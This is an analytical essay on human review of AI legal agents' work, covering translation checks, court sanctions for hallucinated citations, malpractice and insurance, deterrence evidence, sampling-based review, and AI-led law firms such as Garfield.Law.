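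A competent Chinese translator would notice 特许 at once, but problems with the terms in the last row of the table are harder to catch. For example, 法人 means "legal entity" in both Chinese and Japanese, but Meng and colleagues note that the types of entity and the ways of registering them differ. A translator could reasonably approve the term in a sentence that is wrong about the client's company.

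The lawyer can reduce this risk by approving the English text first and giving the translator a short list of the terms the advice depends on, each with a plain definition. The translator then confirms that the Chinese text means the same thing and raises any term without a close match. The approval gate should hold the email until both have approved it, and cancel both approvals if either version changes. Otherwise the agent could correct a sentence in the English text and leave the old advice in the Chinese one.

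If no translator is available, the lawyer could have a separate AI system translate the Chinese text back into English without seeing the original. The lawyer would then have a good chance of seeing "special authorization" where the original had "patent". But if the second system makes the same mistake as the first, it will translate 特许 as "patent" and the lawyer will miss the error. This check is better than approving the email unread, but a poor substitute for review by a person who knows both languages.

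A rule for multilingual legal work should require a lawyer to approve the content and a qualified translator to approve the translation, unless one person can competently do both. The lawyer owes the client competent advice in whatever language the client receives it, so a translator's signature should not replace the lawyer's. The American Translators Association's certification is evidence of a translator's skill, but it does not license the translator to practise law, and a translator who certifies the wording has not vouched for the advice.

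Incoming documents need a different arrangement. Suppose the agent reads 3,000 Japanese emails from the other side and summarises them in English. Paying a translator to check every summary would be excessive. Spulak quotes federal advice to use machine translation to get the gist of a document in an emergency and then send the original to a competent translator. Similarly, a firm could have a translator check only the emails it intends to rely on. But the agent may misread an important email and mark it as irrelevant, so that no translator sees it. The translator should therefore also read a random sample of the emails the agent rejected.

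## Sanctions, malpractice liability and whether they make lawyers check

A lawyer who approves an agent's brief faces a penalty for a mistake only if somebody finds it, connects it to that lawyer and decides to punish it. Sign-off mainly helps with the second step, because it puts one person's name on the document, and does little to help anyone find the mistake. If opponents and judges noticed half of all false citations, and judges penalised half of the lawyers they caught, a lawyer who filed one would have a one-in-four chance of a penalty. The chance would be much lower if the agent had missed a controlling case, since an opponent who had also missed it would not complain.

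### What courts do to the lawyers they catch

Judges can fine a lawyer, make them pay the other side's fees, strike the brief, remove them from the case or refer them to a disciplinary body, but many respond more mildly. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that about 28 per cent of recorded incidents ended in warnings and about 19 per cent in monetary penalties. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main public database of such cases in October 2026. Only 158 of them listed a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction.

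Similar mistakes can have very different consequences. One federal appeals court reminded a creditor's lawyer who had made citation errors to "exercise care and diligence", over a dissent that called for sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Another lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in the opponent's fees, and the judge recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

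The penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer does after the mistake is discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill in 2023 for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed. Crabill had discovered the fake cases before a hearing, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. Courts have good reasons to reward candour, but this leniency weakens the incentive to check beforehand, because a lawyer who checks nothing and confesses promptly may get off with a warning.

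### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

In a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. The city's lawyers filed four of the six fake citations, and lawyers for the plaintiff, Tom Withers, filed the other two. According to the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the court discovered the fakes when it tried to look up the cases. All four lawyers first learned of the fakes in their own filings when the judge demanded an explanation in December 2025, and apparently neither side had noticed the other's.

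Kathryn Williams, a partner in a Texas firm, drafted the city's papers with research software that the firm had used for only about 90 days. She told the court that the software covered the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern. The firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify the software's output independently, but Williams did not do so. The judge counted the policy against her because it showed that she knew about the safeguard and ignored it. A policy can therefore increase a lawyer's punishment even when it has not led to any checking. An approval gate might not have helped either, since Williams would probably have been the one approving the work.

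Each brief also carried the signature of a local lawyer, because that court requires out-of-state lawyers to have one join them. A second signature adds no protection if each lawyer assumes the other has checked the brief. Both local lawyers admitted that they had not reviewed the filings they signed, and one of them, Mark McClinton, had previously let Williams add his signature to documents he hadn't read. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp".

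Judge Sharion Aycock issued the sanctions on 8 June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Williams had to pay $3,500, and Kathleen Wilson, who had drafted the plaintiff's brief, had to pay $2,500. The judge barred both from appearing in the district for two years. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case and referred them for discipline. She had already cancelled the trial, and the clients got 60 days to find new lawyers.

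Wilson's later conduct is the case's most direct evidence about deterrence. At the hearing in January 2026, she apologised and said she had not known that AI could invent cases, which the judge did not believe. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not verified AI-generated text. Being caught and questioned in open court evidently did not make her check, but this does not show that the fine failed, because she had not yet been fined in Mississippi.

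### Lawyers punished for someone else's work

A lawyer who relies on an agent is in much the same position as one who hires a freelancer. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, an immigration case in New Mexico, Felipe Millan paid a freelance lawyer to do research. Thomson Reuters reports that the freelancer returned a brief with several hallucinated cases, Millan did not check them, and the court referred him to the state bar. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists the case among those in which lawyers said they lacked time to check carefully. This reason is unlikely to become rarer, since firms buy agents to save time.

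Courts can also punish a supervisor inside a firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm and removed them from the case. One had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions. Another, the head of the practice group, had not used ChatGPT but had not checked the citations either. The judge did not sanction the firm itself, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this kind of misconduct.

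In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided five days before the *Withers* sanctions, the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. Their request to correct the brief had not disclosed the use of AI, and the court wrote that an honest account might have led to lesser sanctions. According to Vaquill AI, the court also required their firm to file certifications for two years. Including the firm makes sense if it decides how much time its lawyers get for review, because a fine on the lawyer alone wouldn't change that.

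### Two warnings from the High Court in London

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales considered two sets of false citations together. One came from a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one was attributed to the judge dealing with the claim. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

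The other set came from a junior barrister who had cited five fake cases while acting for a homeless man. The court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because of unanswered questions about who had supervised her. It referred her to her regulator. It also warned that guidance on AI was not enough by itself and that those who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to ensure compliance. In future cases, the court would ask whether they had.

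In autumn 2026 the court dealt with a senior prosecutor who had done much the same thing. Ravinder Dhillon, representing the Crown Prosecution Service, cited a case that did not exist, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory". Lawyers had widely discussed the *Ayinde* warning, which was more than a year old, but it evidently did not lead Dhillon to look up the case. A rule that applied only to lawyers who knowingly used an AI tool might not have done so either.

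### What a client can recover

Court sanctions do little for a client who has lost money. The client has to sue the lawyer for malpractice, the American term for professional negligence, and prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss. If the mistake happened in a lawsuit, the client must usually show that they would have won or got a better result without it.

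Malpractice law and the certification rules cover different mistakes. A client can easily prove that a lawyer who cited an invented case was careless, but may have lost nothing if the judge would have ruled the same way. A missed controlling decision may never lead to a sanction, but it can lose the case and so support a large malpractice claim. An email that the agent copied to the other side could also support one.

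Proving the loss is still difficult. Suppose a court decision the agent missed would have raised the client's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent. Most American courts would award nothing, because the client would probably have lost anyway. An English court could award something for the lost chance. The client also has to find out about the missed decision, and the lawyer they would sue is the person best placed to tell them.

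A client can be harmed when their lawyer fails to catch an opponent's mistake. ABA Journal describes the appeal of a man named Torres, whose lawyer did not object to fake cases in the trial court and then repeated them in a proposed order that the court adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on the fake cases was an error, but held that Torres had forfeited the point through his lawyer's conduct.

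### Insurance and AI agents

Lawyers' malpractice insurance typically covers the cost of defending against a client's claim and any damages, but not fines or court sanctions. In a case like *Withers*, a lawyer would normally pay the $3,500 personally, while the insurer would pay most of a client's $400,000 claim. Insurance protects clients, because many lawyers couldn't pay such a sum. It also spares lawyers most of the cost of their worst mistakes, though they may pay higher premiums later.

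American lawyers' malpractice policies don't seem to have any standard wording on AI agents, but other business policies give some idea of what insurers might do. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. It was written for several kinds of liability insurance, including errors and omissions cover, which includes malpractice insurance. A firm whose policy contained that wording could lose its cover for a brief written by an AI agent even if a lawyer had read every line. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available for general business liability policies in January 2026, but they matter less here because those policies don't usually cover bad legal advice.

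Even if a malpractice policy doesn't mention AI, an insurer could dispute whether an agent's unsupervised act counts as the lawyer's professional service. If the agent emails wrong advice that no lawyer has seen, the insurer might argue that nobody at the firm provided a legal service. A lawyer's recorded approval would make that argument much weaker. Sign-off could therefore help the firm keep its coverage, whether or not it makes the advice more accurate.

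An insurer could also use its application form to encourage checking. If a firm states on the form that lawyers review all AI output, and an investigation after a claim shows that they don't, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy for misrepresentation. That could cost the firm far more than the median fine. The risk would give the managers who sign the application a reason to find out whether their lawyers do the reviews.

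### What the software vendor pays

Rule 11 applies to the people who present a paper to the court, and a software company does not present one. In *Withers*, the lawyers had used two AI products, and the judge sanctioned neither product's maker. The firm's main recourse is its contract with the vendor, but such contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and limit damages to the fees paid over some recent period. If a firm pays $6,000 a year for an agent and the agent's mistake costs a client $400,000, a cap of one year's fees would leave the firm or its insurer with at least $394,000 of the loss.

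Advertising law may be a bigger risk for vendors. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of hallucination cases, reviewed legal technology companies' past and current marketing. He found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

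The European Union's new product liability law covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so it would not help a business that lost a lawsuit because of an agent's brief.

### The fall in recorded cases

Charlotin began collecting decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. The database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, and does not claim to cover all fake citations. Most of the American entries (885 of 1,492 in October) involve people representing themselves in court.

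Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a rate that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of hallucinations. Even with the fall, the 1,390 cases from 2026 outnumber those from all earlier years combined.

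Some of the fall may come from delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 cases at the end of December 2025. But subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so about a quarter of those had not been added by the end of 2025. The third-quarter count would match the present first-quarter count if late additions raised it by 23 per cent.

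The pace at which Charlotin adds cases provides a rough check, because it includes old decisions as well as new ones.

| Date of count | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

If late additions explained the whole fall, this pace should have held steady. It changed little until October and then dropped by about a third. So there was probably a real decline, but it seems to have begun later than the quarterly figures suggest. The pace may also have dropped because Charlotin had less of a backlog to add, or less time to add it.

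### Whether the fall shows deterrence

There is little evidence from before 2026 that sanctions deter lawyers. The court's punishment of two lawyers in *Mata* in June 2023 received worldwide publicity, but by Vaquill AI's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in 2026 by early October. *Who Checks the Citations?* concluded that sanctions had not deterred lawyers as expected. Practitioners writing in the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) had hoped that public embarrassment would be enough, but decided by March 2026 that neither ridicule nor small fines had worked. Both conclusions came before most of the decline.

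Lawyers and litigants were using AI much more, so sanctions may still have reduced the number of false citations per AI-assisted filing. In the federal complaints that Williams cites, the share of text flagged as AI-generated had reached about 18 per cent by 2026. If use kept growing during 2026 while the number of recorded cases fell, the rate of recorded fakes per AI-assisted filing fell even faster. But better models would also lower that rate, and complaints are an imperfect guide because they usually cite less case law than briefs do.

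The count would also fall if courts noticed or discussed fewer of the mistakes. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Those are harder to find than an invented case. Judges may also have grown tired of the subject. The database requires more than a passing reference to AI, so a decision that simply strikes a bad citation in a footnote may not be counted.

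The decisions also appear long after the conduct they punish. The *Withers* briefs date from late 2025, and the sanctions from June 2026. If those sanctions made other lawyers more careful over the summer, the effect might not show up in the database until the end of the year or later.

The database could help separate the effect of deterrence from that of better technology. Self-represented litigants have no licence to lose, and many know little about sanctions, but they use many of the same AI models as lawyers. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster than cases involving self-represented litigants, that would be some evidence that sanctions deter lawyers, although lawyers also have better research tools. If both fell at the same rate, better models would be the more likely explanation. The quarterly figures Robert reports do not separate the two groups, but the database records who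 used the AI in each case, so a researcher could make the comparison.

British figures are no more conclusive. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the United Kingdom. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 per cent as involving people without a lawyer and 18 per cent as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes. In early 2025, Lee expected better technology to solve most of the problem by now, but says that was wrong.

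### Comparing courts with and without a certification rule

Comparing filings in courts that require certification with filings in courts that do not would be the best test of whether it makes people check, but no published study seems to have done this. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* says that nobody centrally collects reliable data on sanctions, so neither Congress nor the courts can tell whether judges' orders on AI deter false citations. It proposes that the federal judiciary report the totals.

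National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already violates Rule 11, so a further certification would not change that lawyer's incentives. This is plausible for lawyers who know the rules and ignore them, but less persuasive for those who forget to check, because a form that asks about citations just before filing may remind them. The article notes that the federal districts of Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output, but it doesn't compare them with other districts.

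Researchers could test whether the Tenth Circuit's new rule, which takes effect in January 2027, reduces fake citations. They could randomly sample briefs filed there before and after that date, do the same in a similar court without such a rule, and check every citation themselves. Counting only the fakes that judges mention could be misleading, because a court that adopts a rule may also start looking harder and so record more cases even as filers improve. The effect of the rule would be the change in the rate of fake citations in the Tenth Circuit minus the change in the other court. This removes the effect of better AI models, provided that lawyers in both places adopt them at the same pace.

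Such a study would have to be large. If the rule cut the share of briefs containing a fake case from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 5,400 briefs in each of the four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Automated checkers could screen the citations first, so that people would look up only the flagged ones.

Individual judges' orders might provide even better evidence. Many federal trial courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and some judges require certification while others on the same court do not. Comparing briefs filed before the two groups would come close to a randomised experiment, though the judges who issue such orders may also be known for strictness.

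### What it would take to make checking pay

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing because failing to check would cost them more. In Cao's model, checking is worthwhile when *g* × Δ*q* is at least *c*. The term *g* is how reliably a check separates good work from bad, on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ*q* is how much is at stake in telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of the check. Sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to a lawyer's reputation raise Δ*q*. Cao cites no data on how many lawyers check.

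Take a hypothetical brief in which an AI agent cites 40 cases. Reading them all would take a lawyer six hours and 40 minutes, which costs $2,000 at $300 an hour. Suppose 5 per cent of such briefs contain a false citation, and the court catches and punishes half of them. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 2.5 per cent chance of a penalty. With a $3,000 fine, the expected cost is $75, so a lawyer who cared only about money would not read the cases. The penalty would have to reach $80,000 to make reading them all worthwhile.

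Confirming only that each case exists might take a minute per citation and cost $200 in all. A penalty of $8,000 would justify that expense. A suspension or the loss of a major client can easily cost a lawyer more than $8,000, and sometimes more than $80,000. So the threat of sanctions may well persuade lawyers to look up every citation, but is less likely to persuade them to read every case.

Better models weaken this incentive. If only 1 per cent of briefs contain a false citation, the penalty needed to justify the full check rises to $400,000. Courts could impose harsher penalties, but catching more false citations may work better. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. In the example, running every brief through a checker and catching 90 per cent of false citations would strengthen the lawyer's incentive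 as much as raising fines by 80 per cent.

Many lawyers check because they want to do the job properly, and would do so without sanctions. Others never consider whether checking is worth the effort, for example because they don't realise that a search engine's answer came from AI.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, for which the pilots received much of the blame. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so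 the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation normally did the work.

A lawyer who signs off on an agent's work could end up in a similar position. In the experiments on checking agents' code and web tasks, people looking for errors still missed about half of them or more. Penalties for missing such errors would often fall on lawyers who had checked. Williams makes the related complaint that legal institutions assign the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that 114 cases involving lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners and small firms, which are less likely to have colleagues or staff who can check a brief.

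Most of the sanctions cases so far do not fit this description. Anyone who had looked up the six citations in *Withers* would have found that the cases did not exist, and all four lawyers admitted that they had not verified them. A lawyer who did a sensible search and still missed a case also has a defence to both sanctions and malpractice claims, if they can prove what they did, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry and a malpractice claim requires carelessness.

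Elish's objection is much stronger for an agent's actions. Suppose a lawyer approves an email to a client on a screen that doesn't list the recipients, the other side receives a copy, and the client sues. The log names the lawyer as the approver, but the vendor designed the screen and capped its own liability, and the firm's managers chose the product and allowed the lawyer two minutes per approval. Listing the recipients on the screen would have prevented the mistake, but punishing the lawyer gives the vendor and the managers little reason to make that change.

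## The cost of reviewing every output, and the alternatives

If a lawyer charges $2,000 to read all 40 cases in an agent's brief, a client in a $5 million dispute can easily afford it, but a tenant disputing a $1,500 security deposit would pay more than they could win. A law firm or a legal aid budget could cover the difference for a few clients. The rest can't get the service because nobody pays for the review.

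A cheap legal service can afford little review of each output. Garfield.Law, the English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, for example, charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action at launch, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, £7.50 pays for two and a quarter minutes of it, with nothing left for the software.

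### Whether unreviewed help is better than none

Many people can't afford a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a Legal Services Corporation figure that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, reports that most middle-income people and small businesses also lack adequate legal help. If a lawyer must approve every AI output, these people may end up with no help rather than help that a lawyer has checked.

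A sign-off rule binds lawyers and perhaps companies that sell legal services, but not a tenant using a general chatbot at home. The rule could therefore remove purpose-built legal tools and leave the general ones, and many people would probably ask ChatGPT instead. The Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a set of papers from a committee on legal regulation, describes two tools at risk from a New York bill to restrict professional advice by AI. One helps tenants with poor housing conditions and the other helps them recover deposits.

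The main reply is that errors by unreviewed AI harm the same people. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has no lawyer to sue, whereas a company whose lawyer misses one can sue the lawyer, who usually has insurance. According to the Utah papers, people in the tenant's position probably could not afford a claim against the AI company. One speaker told the committee that many AI tools come with broad liability waivers, though some may conflict with consumer protection law.

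Which side is right depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Suppose a legal aid organisation can afford to have lawyers review 100 AI answers, and two are still wrong after review. Without review, it could answer 1,000 people, and 100 of the answers would be wrong. It would therefore give 802 more people a right answer and 98 more a wrong one. Dropping review would do more good overall unless a wrong answer did more than about eight times as much harm as a right one did good.

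A letter asking a landlord to fix a boiler falls far below that threshold. A wrong deadline for answering an eviction claim could easily exceed it, because a tenant who would otherwise have gone to court might stay at home and lose the flat. The strength of the access argument therefore depends on the task, and a single rule for all tasks will be wrong about many of them.

### How people without lawyers check AI

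Owens and colleagues studied 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for a real legal problem, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the writers compared answers from several AI models. Some posted the AI's advice for others to criticise before acting on it. Most accounts mentioned no checking.

The researchers conclude that people usually act on AI advice because it reads like a lawyer's and reassures them. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. People can look up a statute without mentioning it in a post, and those who write about their legal problems on Reddit may not be typical. The study also did not measure how many errors people found when they did check.

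Self-represented litigants often have to make the same certifications as lawyers, including in Florida, the Tenth Circuit and, as Williams points out, New York. If a New York judge has adopted the state's model rule, these litigants must also understand the AI tool's "capabilities and limitations".

Self-represented litigants who use AI in effect sign off on its legal work themselves. They can check in a free database whether a case exists, but they are much less likely to know whether it supports the argument or whether a higher court has overruled it. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI's legal writing. They might catch almost no errors subtler than an invented case, so the certification makes them answerable without doing much for accuracy. In one extreme example, a self-represented litigant's filing in Arizona contained more than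 1,000 hallucinations, according to a preliminary report in the Utah Supreme Court committee's January papers.

AI also helps some of these litigants. Williams notes that it can make an incoherent filing readable, although some judges say the filings are now better organised but the arguments haven't improved. A court that wants fewer fake citations from them could use the form they sign to explain how to look up a case. That would cost very little and would at least tell them what the check involves.

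### Checking a random sample

A firm that can't afford to review every output can have a lawyer review a random sample. This works best when an agent does the same job many times, such as writing letters demanding payment of a debt. As with the contract summaries in Opinion 512, the lawyer uses the sample to judge the rest. A lawyer who reads 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the letters contain errors. If 1 per cent did, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

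The required sample hardly grows with the number of letters. By reading 300, the firm learns about as much about 100,000 letters as it would about 10,000, so review becomes cheaper per letter as the firm expands.

This calculation assumes that the lawyer notices every error. In the experiments on checking agents' work, people often missed about half. If this lawyer does the same, finding no errors in 300 letters shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. The lawyer should therefore spend longer on each sampled letter than would be possible if every letter had to be reviewed. The lawyer also has to draw a new sample after the vendor updates the model or the firm starts pursuing a different kind of debt, because the earlier result no longer applies.

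A low error rate can still include a few serious errors. If 1 per cent of letters contain an error, a firm that sends 20,000 letters a year sends 200 with errors. Most might have a misspelt name, but perhaps one letter in 2,000 misleads a client into dropping a valid claim until it is too late to sue. About ten clients a year would lose their claims this way, yet a sample of 300 letters would have an 86 per cent chance of containing none of these errors. To be 95 per cent confident that such errors are rarer than one in 2,000, the lawyer would have to read about 6,000 letters without finding one.

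It makes sense for a lawyer to read every output where one mistake could do serious harm, such as advice on claims close to the time limit, and to sample the rest. Choosing risky outputs for review will catch more of the serious errors. The firm should record those results separately from the sample's, because the error rate in risky outputs is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest.

Sampling corrects few errors directly, because nobody reads most of the outputs. It mainly helps the firm decide whether to keep using the agent and for which tasks. Some rules also forbid sampling. From January 2027, for example, a California lawyer who checks only a sample of the citations in a court paper will violate a new state statute.

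### Technology-assisted review

For more than a decade, courts have allowed lawyers in discovery (disclosure in England) to measure the results of document review instead of reading every document. Discovery requires each side to find and hand over its own relevant documents. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels to sort the rest. A federal judge in New York approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and the English High Court did so in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016. Each case involved roughly three million documents.

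Lawyers can test the result by estimating recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found. For example, the software might select 12,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers might read those and find 8,000 relevant. They then read a random 1,500 of the 88,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1 per cent. That suggests that the software missed about 880 relevant documents, so its recall is about 90 per cent (8,000 out of 8,880). With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly be from 85 to 94 per cent. The lawyers have read 13,500 documents instead of 100,000.

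This method can measure omissions, the hardest errors to find in a brief, because the documents are a fixed set and each one is either relevant or not. But nobody has a complete list of the authorities and facts that a brief should have contained. Williams adds that a generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set, so a judgment about it does not carry over to the next, and concludes that statistical methods do not apply to generated text.

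When the work is repetitive, a lawyer can sample it to estimate how much is wrong, as with ten thousand demand letters based on similar invoices. Sampling is much harder to use for 40 briefs about 40 different disputes, because the error rate in the first 39 would be only a rough guide to the fortieth.

### What has happened at Garfield.Law

Philip Young, the solicitor who founded Garfield.Law, planned from the start to move from reviewing every output to reviewing a sample. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorised the firm in 2025, holds named solicitors responsible for all of the system's outputs and requires the firm to carry insurance. A solicitor is therefore accountable for a letter even if they haven't read it, so the SRA can hold someone to account without requiring sign-off on every output.

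Young told Legal IT Insider (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*) that he was checking everything before it went out and would later adopt a "risk-based sampling approach". The Law Gazette observed at the time that he could not keep checking everything himself if the service became popular.

The firm also relies on conventional software with fixed rules to control its language models, Young and his co-founder Daniel Long said in *Garfield Law*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview from August 2025. That software determines, for example, whether a claim is over the £10,000 limit or too old to bring. Long said the team had spent more time testing the product than building it, and that some of the tests used AI to play clients with debts to collect. Young said the firm was meeting the regulator every quarter.

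A year after Garfield was authorised, a lawyer was still checking the documents that language models drafted, according to Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*. Young said in the same article that lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". That is possible, because a reviewer of very accurate drafts can introduce more errors than they correct. But lawyers would also change very little if they had stopped reading closely, and Young has a commercial interest in needing less of their time. Garfield could help settle the question by publishing how many documents its lawyers changed and having outside solicitors mark a sample of the documents before and after review.

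The results published so far do not include an error rate. By June 2026, users had started more than 600 claims and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The firm had also won its first trial, in which the judge awarded a freelance consultant the full £7,000 she was owed and dismissed the counterclaim. The consultant had used Garfield to prepare the claim, the reply to the counterclaim and four witness statements, and a barrister argued the case in court.

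*A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) reports that she paid about £400 for the service and that no human lawyer was involved in preparing the documents. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Young's account of the firm's checks two months earlier. In any case, one win is weak evidence of accuracy. The papers were good enough to survive scrutiny by the other side's lawyers and a judge, but a claimant who is owed the money can win with flawed papers. The total recovered is also weak evidence, because it depends heavily on whether debtors can pay.

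### Services that no lawyer approves

Utah's supreme court started a trial in August 2020 that might have produced better evidence. The trial, known as a "sandbox", lets companies offer services that would otherwise count as unauthorised legal practice, and it can run until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. But it authorised only one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and the company behind it withdrew without launching. Three companies that used software with some lawyer involvement also took part.

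Utah's experience therefore provides almost no evidence of how accurate AI is without a lawyer. Clients of the three companies made few complaints, but according to the committee's papers, the data were limited and there are no comparable figures for ordinary law firms. People who get wrong legal advice may also never find out. The trial does show that vetting companies takes a lot of work, since two full-time staff were not enough.

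A working group of the Utah Supreme Court's committee now proposes to skip the vetting. Its draft report of August 2026 would exempt AI tools from the unauthorised practice rule if they carry clear notices that the tool is not a lawyer and can make mistakes, and that what users type is not confidential and could be used in litigation. The draft leaves open whether a lawyer must have any role. Texas has a similar exemption for software and does not require a lawyer's involvement.

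Colorado is more cautious. In September 2025, its regulator adopted a policy of not prosecuting certain providers, which IAALS describes as the first such policy. The Utah draft lists the policy's safeguards, which include supervision by a lawyer or some other quality assurance. A notice alone warns users to be careful but gives them no way to check the advice. The policy sensibly excludes cases about imprisonment, personal safety or custody, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good.

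Arizona has relaxed a different rule by letting people without a law licence own a law firm, though only an Arizona lawyer may give legal advice there, according to Mondaq's *So you want to start an Arizona alternative business structure*. In June 2026, a committee recommended a licence for one such firm on condition that a compliance lawyer audit its internal policies twice a year, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-99* (2026). Such an audit can confirm that a firm has a procedure for reviewing AI output, but not that the advice is right.

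England has gone further than any of these states. In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Its software applies fixed rules and flags cases that call for judgment for a person to review. Fixed rules are easier to test than a language model because the same facts always produce the same answer. The lawyer Sönke Lund warned Thomas that the software may not recognise when a case falls under an exception missing from its rules. Lund also doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment.

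### Testing a tool once for everyone

Firms that each test the same product repeat one another's work. If 1,000 firms each had a lawyer read 300 AI summaries, at ten minutes per summary, they would spend 50,000 hours in total. A single laboratory could check 3,000 summaries in 500 hours and get a more precise result than any one firm. Small firms and legal aid organisations would gain the most, since they are the least able to run their own tests.

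Williams proposes that computer scientists supply this evidence through shared measures of error, regularly updated benchmarks, and testing kits that firms can run on their own confidential files. The kits matter because a tool that does well on published court decisions may do badly on a firm's scanned contracts. Existing official approvals do not provide this evidence. The New York courts' technology division approves AI tools for court staff as technically safe to use, but its approval does not mean that a tool suits any particular legal task.

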